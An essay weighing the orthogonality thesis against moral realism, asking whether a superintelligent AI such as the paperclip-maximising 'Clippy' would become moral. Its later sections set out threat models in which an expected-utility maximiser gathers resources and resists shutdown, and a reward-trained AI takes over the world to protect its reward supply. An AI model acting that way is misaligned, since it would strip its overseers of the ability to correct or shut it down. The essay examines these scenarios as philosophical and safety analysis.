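The standard example is Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, one commenter asked whether Clippy is insufficiently sane, since it fails to reach true conclusions about morality. Another answered that Clippy knows what is moral but doesn't care.

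An opponent then compared Clippy to a creationist who knows what other people believe about the earth but doesn't care. Unlike the creationist, who is wrong about the earth's age, Clippy may not be wrong about anything. It can correctly predict which actions people will call immoral. But this may mean only that Clippy knows what humans value, and a moral realist thinks there is more to know about morality than that.

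Another commenter compared "morality" to a word in an imaginary world where everybody speaks the same language and calls it "the Language". When aliens arrive, philosophers debate whether the aliens have the Language. They do if the word means any language, but not if it means the one humans speak. Similarly, Clippy has a morality if "morality" means any set of values, but not if it means only ours.

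The usual definition of a highly intelligent AI also makes Clippy seem possible. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which defends the orthogonality thesis, defines such an AI by what it can do, which includes debating the role of religion in politics at least as well as an average person. An AI could do that by knowing the arguments and how people react to them, without being moved by any of them itself.

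### The moral realist's reply

A moral realist can answer that this underestimates what intelligence involves. According to *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, some intelligent people are creationists, but we should still expect an AI that can reason generally to realise that evolution is true. Similarly, an agent 100,000 times as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann might realise that some things aren't worth doing. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is little evidence that developers would end up with one.

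The comparison supports the claim that the agent would know moral truths, if there are any, more than the claim that it would act on them. This is because a creationist who accepts evolution has changed a belief, but Clippy would have to change what it pursues.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If so, Clippy could believe that making paperclips is pointless and still make them. A realist may reject this theory and hold that anyone who truly sees that an act is wrong is thereby motivated not to do it. But *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* reports that Bostrom thought the orthogonality thesis could be true even if the realist is right about this, and *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* describes the thesis as compatible with many philosophical positions that seem to contradict it.

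A motive can be too weak to determine what someone does. The doctor who lights another cigarette has a motive not to, but her craving is stronger. An AI might have some motive to do right and a much stronger desire for paperclips. The realist can fairly call that irrational, since the AI would be acting against its own judgement. But this only shows that something can be extremely intelligent and still irrational in that way.

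Some realists go further and say that nobody fully understands another creature's suffering without being moved by it, so Clippy would not fully understand suffering. Critics reply that this is a disagreement about the word "understand". If understanding includes being moved, an AI could fail to understand suffering and still predict exactly what causes it, and prediction is all it needs to make paperclips.

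The writer A. Nobody gives a different reason for doubting that an AGI would become moral. On this view, human morality came from evolution and life in society, while AGI will come from engineers competing with one another, so it will put efficiency first. The point about competition is serious. The point about evolution doesn't show that there are no moral truths, since our ability to count presumably evolved too, and we still discover truths about numbers.

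### A possible mind and a likely one

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can make a mistake similar to the proponent's. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worried that people defend a reading of the thesis that is true but useless and then rely on one that is useful but implausible. Even if some possible mind is both brilliant and devoted to paperclips, it doesn't follow that the AIs people build are likely to have goals unrelated to their intelligence.

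Geraschenko asked readers to consider several kinds of arbitrarily powerful agent, including one with circular preferences and one that wants to maximise phlogiston. Chemists once believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, but it doesn't exist. An intelligent agent would find that out, and it is hard to say what it would want afterwards. So at least some goals don't combine easily with knowledge. A realist could say the same about paperclips, but would have to show that paperclips lack value in something like the way phlogiston lacks existence.

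*Orthogonality is expensive* makes a more practical objection. Building an AI that could pursue any goal equally well is possible but takes too many resources, because an agent learns more efficiently if it ignores whatever its goal doesn't require. So in practice goals and abilities will be connected. But this connection doesn't make an AI more likely to be moral, since one that runs a paperclip factory would learn a good deal about wire and perhaps nothing about justice.

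The proponent even used the orthogonality thesis to support the original argument. If almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can the goal of being rational for its own sake, so an AI with this goal is possible. That is correct, but the argument has the same weakness. The thesis also allows for Clippy, and it gives us no reason to expect one AI rather than the other.

### "More rational" and "rational enough"

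Some arguments about AI require only that one system be more rational than another, while others require that AI pass a threshold for counting as rational. Comparative arguments are easier to support, because we can often tell which of two systems is more rational without knowing whether either is rational.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has objected to the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that someone who accepts its practical version can't regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. His argument is comparative and involves no threshold. It relies only on the idea that people who know more tend to behave better.

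Aaronson's argument may be right about people without applying to AI. A farmer who cares about her animals and learns that fish feel pain will probably treat her fish better. Someone who enjoys cruelty could use the same fact to be crueller. If education usually improves people, that may be because most of them already care about others to some extent. Before applying the argument to an AI, we would have to know that it cares about others too.

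The argument that "any sufficiently sane mind would accept this" depends on a threshold of sanity that it doesn't specify. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because minds well below any plausible threshold can add. But nobody knows how much sanity a mind would need to accept a moral claim, or whether any amount would be enough.

We can make the 2013 argument comparative by taking "rational" to mean "responsive to evidence". Its claim would then be that the more responsive an AGI is to evidence, the more likely it is to discover moral truths, if there are any. This is plausible, but it would be true even if the likelihood rose only from 1% to 2%, which would not be reassuring.

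The proponent's suggestion that AI will become safer gradually, because unfriendly gadgets don't sell, has a similar gap. Such a trend would be good, but a critic objected that there is no second chance for the market to correct a catastrophe. Gradual improvement is enough for toasters, because a bad toaster burns down one kitchen and the manufacturer redesigns it. A very powerful AI may be safer than last year's and still not be safe enough, so the argument still needs a threshold.

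### Would a rational AI be a dangerous maximiser?

People who fear AGI sometimes begin from the same premise as the proponent and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. AGI research aims at rational agents.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility.
3. An agent that maximises expected utility will, for almost any goal, gather resources and resist anyone who tries to shut it down.
4. Therefore, AGI research is likely to produce dangerous agents.

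This argument also fails if "rational" keeps one meaning throughout. If it means effective, developers are certainly aiming at rational agents, but an effective program, such as a route planner, needn't maximise anything. If it means coherent, the step from rationality to maximising expected utility is much easier to defend. But developers aim at coherence only indirectly, the coherence arguments don't guarantee it, and a coherent agent may have a harmless goal or one that concerns only the next hour. If it means responsive to evidence, an agent's rationality implies nothing about what it wants.

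An agent that values rationality for its own sake might gather computers to think better, which could be dangerous. It might also reconsider a harmful goal. Either way, someone who rejects the proponent's argument because nobody is building such agents can't rely on those agents here.

Hallquist's commenters discussed an example in which the danger depends on such details. One critic compared training an AI with rewards to training a dog with treats, which works until the dog learns it can jump onto the counter and steal them. An AI that learned to reward itself might take over the world to protect its supply of rewards. The proponent doubted this, because creatures that crave immediate pleasure, such as drug addicts, don't usually make elaborate long-term plans.

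The critic answered that a well-designed AI runs on planning rather than cravings. An agent that maximises its total future reward has a reason to defend itself against anyone who might turn it off. Another commenter suggested setting a cut-off date after which reward no longer counts. An earlier date gives the agent less reason to build defences but also makes it less useful, so a disappointed owner might be tempted to postpone the date. How dangerous the agent is therefore depends on how far ahead it plans, which the word "rational" doesn't specify.

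*ricraz's shortform* describes a gradual spectrum from simple heuristics to agents, whereas people who fear a maximiser also tend to assume that an AI either is one or isn't. On this spectrum, many low-level habits can combine into something that pursues large-scale goals. For example, a person's ordinary concern for others may develop into a systematic attempt to do as much good as possible. If that is right, showing that today's AI systems aren't perfect maximisers does little to show that they are safe, since a system could become steadily more like one.

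The argument for danger is therefore stronger in a comparative form. The more effective an AI is at pursuing a goal that conflicts with ours, the more harm it can do. This version uses "rational" in only one sense and doesn't require the AI to be perfectly coherent or to pass any threshold. It would apply even to an AI that was muddled about many things.

This version gives no reason to expect that an AI's goals will conflict with ours, though. Such an expectation requires separate evidence about how developers train AI systems and how often the result differs from what they intended. It also requires an estimate of how probable a conflict is, not just a showing that one is possible. Econlib (2016), replying to Yudkowsky's case that AGI won't automatically be nice, remarked that all his scenarios are possible in the literal sense of the word, and asked him for an unconditional probability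 with a time frame. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand this century and someone who puts it at one in two within ten years can both agree that a dangerous maximiser is possible.
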